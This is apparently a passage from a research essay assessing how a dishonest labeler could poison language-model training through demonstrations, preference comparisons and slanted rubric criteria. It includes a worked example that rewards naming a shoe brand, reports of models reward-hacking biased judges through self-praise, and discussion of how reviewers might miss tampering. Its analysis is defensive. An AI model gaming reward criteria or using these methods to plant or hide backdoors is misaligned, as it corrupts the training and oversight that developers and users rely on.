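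"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because that makes the training answers more probable, and the rest of the character's behaviour comes with it. To test this, the researchers looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after fine-tuning. One of these was also active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

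Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing accounts come from different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

The effect requires a lot of bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 items and varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% (1,500 items) with subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% (4,500 items) with insecure code. At a company with 40 equally productive writers, 25% would be the entire output of ten of them. The share may matter here because, unlike a backdoor, bad advice on an ordinary subject competes with every honest answer on that subject.

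An attacker who could choose the most damaging examples might need fewer. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one selected 5% of the bad examples led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to 20%. But finding those examples takes white-box selection, so a labeler would have to guess which ones they are.

A smaller share may also be enough if the misbehaviour is tied to one context. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. In 20% of them, the model cheated on small tasks under a system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) that asked it only to pass the grading script. The trained model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 6.7% when all the examples showed cheating. Its behaviour under a normal system prompt didn't change. A paid writer doesn't usually control the system prompt,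 so this is more a warning to developers than a likely attack.

Developers could detect this kind of sabotage early and undo it with little data. The internal pattern that Wang and colleagues found was already stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, before any test question revealed a problem, so a company could monitor it during training. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure ones had caused, and a similar number of good answers about health reduced it to 0.5%.

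### What later training removes

The main reservation about the low counts is that backdoors from demonstrations may be equally fragile. Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning and could remove whatever the labeler planted. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic later training.

Their own tests suggest that the hidden behaviour might not survive further training. When they put all the tampered items at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with clean data, the attack success rate fell to almost zero by the end of 100,000 items. They also trained two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, which had learned to switch to German, to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%, although these examples opposed the hidden behaviour more directly than most ordinary training would.

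Sanderson and colleagues ran the most relevant test in June 2026. They planted a backdoor through demonstrations, then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or PPO with a reward model. When the comparisons were clean, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero for every model. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, even 180 tampered demonstrations had no visible effect after clean DPO.

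However, the backdoor was dormant, and a little tampering at the next stage revived it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, tampering with 1.5% of the comparisons alone (about 640) gave a success rate of 92.8%. Tampering with 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations (about 22) and 1% of the comparisons (about 425) gave 100%. The reported percentages obscure how few demonstrations were needed, because the demonstration dataset is much smaller. Adding 22 demonstrations raised the success rate more than adding roughly 200 comparisons did.

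With PPO, the attack worked only when both the demonstrations and the comparisons contained tampered data, and even then it failed on the smallest model. Tampering with 5% of the comparisons alone had almost no effect. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr report that their attack doesn't need tampered demonstrations.

A labeler who only writes demonstrations would probably fail if the company follows them with clean preference training on the same kind of request. A labeler who does both kinds of work has a better chance. In 2022, OpenAI used the same group of contractors to write demonstrations and rank replies. A company could reduce this risk by assigning the stages to different people or by training on its most trusted data last.

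The evidence on other models and goals is mixed. Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors Hubinger and colleagues planted in a Claude model in 2024 survived standard later training, and survived better in larger models. Sanderson and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which studied models that use software tools to carry out tasks, found that further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and changed the behaviour of the rest.

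Whether a backdoor survives later training may depend as much on what that training covers as on the size of the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker tampered with 0.1% of the pretraining text, which no labeler can do. The backdoor made a model issue a particular command. It survived clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and DPO hardly affected it. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, the comparisons that made the backdoor dormant taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which the backdoor was meant to prevent. Safety training might do much less to counteract a labeler's demonstrations that promote a product or add a flaw to code, but nobody seems to have tested a few dozen of them through the whole training process.

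## Rubrics: writing the rule that scores replies

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that another model uses to score replies the labeler never sees, so one dishonest criterion can affect the scores of many replies. By contrast, a labeler who writes a demonstration supplies the exact words that the model learns to copy.

### What rubric writers do

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether advertising copy is good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the training-data business for *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

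One of Dzieza's interviewees joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people there made up questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that such an answer should meet. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Some interviewees only graded rubrics that others had written. On some projects, workers write rubrics only for requests that current models fail, so they have to find such a request first.

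Mercor's own advertisements are vaguer. One, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and "evaluation materials" to train language models. Workers usually don't know whose model they are training, so a saboteur would have to write rubrics without testing them on that model.

The labeler in this format often controls the prompt, an ideal answer and the scoring rule. If the company also trains the model on the ideal answer, that answer is a demonstration like any other.

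### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, describe the usual procedure. The model in training writes several replies to a prompt. A judge, which is another language model, reads each reply and decides for every criterion whether it holds. Let $g_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be its weight, which is negative for things a reply should avoid. The reward is

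$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A reply earns points for meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. Dividing those points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt asks how to start running again after a knee injury, and a dishonest labeler has added the last criterion below.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
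|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out a gradual plan | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to see a physiotherapist | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends running through sharp pain | −3 | No | No | No |
| Names a certain brand of shoe | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

Replies A and B would score the same without the last line. With it, training favours B.

Reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, then makes high-scoring replies more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the objective in the same form as for RLHF, with the rubric and its judge in place of the reward model.

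Honest comparisons can outweigh a saboteur's flipped one in a reward model. But the judge applies each rubric without averaging it with other people's, so a slanted criterion counts in full on the prompt it was written for.

### What one slanted criterion is worth

A flipped comparison affects one pair of replies, while a rubric criterion can affect many. Suppose the model writes eight replies to the running prompt in each pass through the data, and half of them name the brand. If the replies are otherwise equally good, each of the four that name it beats each of the four that don't, so the single criterion has the same effect as 16 preference pairs. With the five passes Mahmoud and colleagues made, the total would be 80 pairs from 40 scored replies.

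The criterion's weight may matter less than it seems, because GRPO normally divides the differences in reward by their spread among the replies to the same prompt. In this example, the replies score 0.9 or 1.0, which become −1 and +1 after the division. A weight of 50% would have given the same result. The weight matters when the replies also differ on honest criteria, because those differences then make up most of the spread.

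As with rankings, these counts overstate the advantage, because honest rubrics also score every reply to their own prompts. But if no honest rubric has anything to do with shoe brands, the honest rubrics' rewards won't counteract the malicious labeler's push.

A rubric is weaker than a demonstration in that it can only reward what the model already writes. If 1% of replies name a particular brand, the chance that at least one reply does so is about 8% in a sample of eight and 33% in a sample of 40. A rubric therefore seems poorly suited to teaching a specific false fact, unless the labeler words the prompt to draw it out. It is better suited to teaching a general habit, such as agreeing with the user, because the judge gives credit for any wording that fits the criterion.

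### What flawed rubrics have done by accident

Most evidence on bad rubrics comes from people who were trying to write good ones, or from rubrics written by models. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from a public collection. They compared a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three stronger models to check the results.

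With the weaker judge, the reward rose quickly, but much of the gain was false. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share (by weight) of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. In over a third of the errors, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the reply met only some of them.

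The researchers asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored about 1 point higher than the original's on completeness, but 2.9 points lower on conciseness and 0.85 lower on factual correctness.

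Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded replies for including particular content. Such criteria held 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or something was absent. The model learned to write longer replies with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and the judges without rubrics were also language models. Still, the result suggests that a labeler could do damage by leaving out a criterion, which is harder to notice than adding a strange one.

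In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers planted errors in medical answers, and clinicians judged that many of the errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong dosages and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

None of this evidence measures what one saboteur could do. Nearly every rubric in the Mahmoud study leaned the same way, but a saboteur would write only a few.

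### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing a slanted criterion. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. A second judge added 0.5 to the ordinary score whenever a reply showed a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a blessing, praise of the reply itself and a particular format.

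The model learned to exploit the self-praise bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Its score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with the bonus, whereas it would have risen to 47.4 with an unbiased judge.

In the other two combinations, the model never learned to add blessings when following instructions or to use the special format for health questions. The researchers suspect that it produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus, which fits the arithmetic for the shoe brand. The features it found soonest tended to be those that already appeared in good replies. On the instruction data, it took 116 steps to exploit the bonus for certain words, which appeared slightly more often in good replies than in bad ones, and 478 steps for self-praise, which appeared less often in good replies.

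If the ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.5 is a third of the maximum total, much more than the 10% in the shoe example. The bonus also applied to every prompt in the dataset. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training can find and amplify one slanted line, but not that it would do so if the line appeared in only a few dozen rubrics.

### An editor who meant to do harm

Only one published experiment seems to involve a deliberately dishonest rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who could edit the text of one general rubric, which a judge used to choose the better of two replies. The attacker could not change the judge or the replies. To pass the developer's check, the edited rubric had to agree with human labels on a benchmark at least as well as the original did. The attacker's aim was to make it agree less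 with human labels on a different dataset.

The table shows the largest effects with Qwen3-14B as the judge.

| Task | Rubric | Agreement on benchmark | Agreement on other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Original | 72.8% | 61.9% |
| Helpfulness | Tampered | 73.2% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | Original | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Harmlessness | Tampered | 70.6% | 54.7% |

In blind comparisons, people and language models tended to prefer the tampered rubrics. Having three judges vote recovered at most 3.7 points of the lost agreement. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark helped in some cases, but in the worst case the full 27.9-point loss remained.

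Ding and colleagues then used the judge's choices to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. On the other datasets, an outside judge preferred the model trained with the tampered rubric over one trained with the original in only about 40% to 42% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. One tampered helpfulness rubric favoured short answers, and the model trained with it sometimes replied with a single token.

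This attacker had far more power than a contractor. The rubric applied to every item, and the attacker used the correct labels to test many rewrites on samples of both datasets and find the ones that did damage. Some of the damage didn't require bad intent, since rewriting the helpfulness rubric without any feedback lowered agreement by 4.7 points, about half of the 9.5-point drop from the attack.

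There appears to be no published experiment in which a dishonest labeler writes ordinary rubrics for individual prompts. The claim that this format gives a labeler a lot of control is therefore inferred, mainly from accidental flaws and from biases that applied to the whole dataset.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

The inference could fail because companies review this work. Dzieza describes reviewers, and Longreads (2026) quotes a screenwriter who typed rubrics and then queued on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. A criterion that names a brand is plain text, so a reviewer could question it at once. Counting the brand names in each worker's criteria would also expose it, as with edited replies.

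Odd weights and missing criteria are harder to judge. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. A panel of AI personas decided which criteria were essential, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a saboteur's skewed weights would look like common mistakes.

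They also damaged 60 sound rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier reached 75%, but it compared each damaged rubric with the original, and a company reviewing a saboteur's work has no honest original. The company could ask a second expert to write a rubric for the same prompt, which would take several more hours.

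Automatic repair would catch some of this. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric until that answer loses points. For example, under a rubric that required only the capital of France, an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two replies 77.1% of the time on average, versus 74.0% for the best alternative. Training with them gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

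A language model, not people, wrote the rubrics in that study. The method should work well on omissions, because a bad answer that gets full marks reveals a missing criterion. It is less likely to remove an added criterion about a shoe brand, since an answer can name the brand and still be good.

Checking the judge wouldn't help with that criterion either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures how far the training judge overrates replies by having a stronger judge score them with the same rubric. Both judges would correctly mark the reply as naming the brand. A judge without the rubric, like the ones in the Mahmoud study, is more likely to detect that replies have got worse.

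### Other criteria and other prompts

The legitimate criteria on the same prompt also limit the damage. Reply C in the running example names the brand but scores below Reply A because it leaves out the advice about a physiotherapist. A criterion worth 10% can decide between equally good replies, but it can't make the model give up something worth 20%. A labeler who wants harmful replies has to give the harmful criterion a large weight or remove the criteria that conflict with it, and either change is easier to notice than one extra line.

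A labeler who writes rubrics also reaches few prompts. At four hours per rubric, one person working full-time writes about 40 in a month, which would be 0.3% of the medical prompts in the Mahmoud study. With eight replies per prompt and five passes, the judge would score 1,600 replies with those rubrics. If 1% of the replies showed the behaviour the labeler wanted, training would have about 16 to reinforce. By the same reasoning, training had about 21 such replies to reinforce when the trigger-word attack of Rando and Tramèr began to work, but that attack needed more than 2,000 tampered comparisons.

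That comparison makes rubrics look powerful for the work they take, but it assumes that a habit learned on 40 prompts carries over to others, which nobody seems to have tested. The closest evidence is the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted with 200 carefully selected prompts and reference answers, since a reference answer resembles a rubric with a single criterion. But at four hours each, 200 rubrics would take one person 100 working days.
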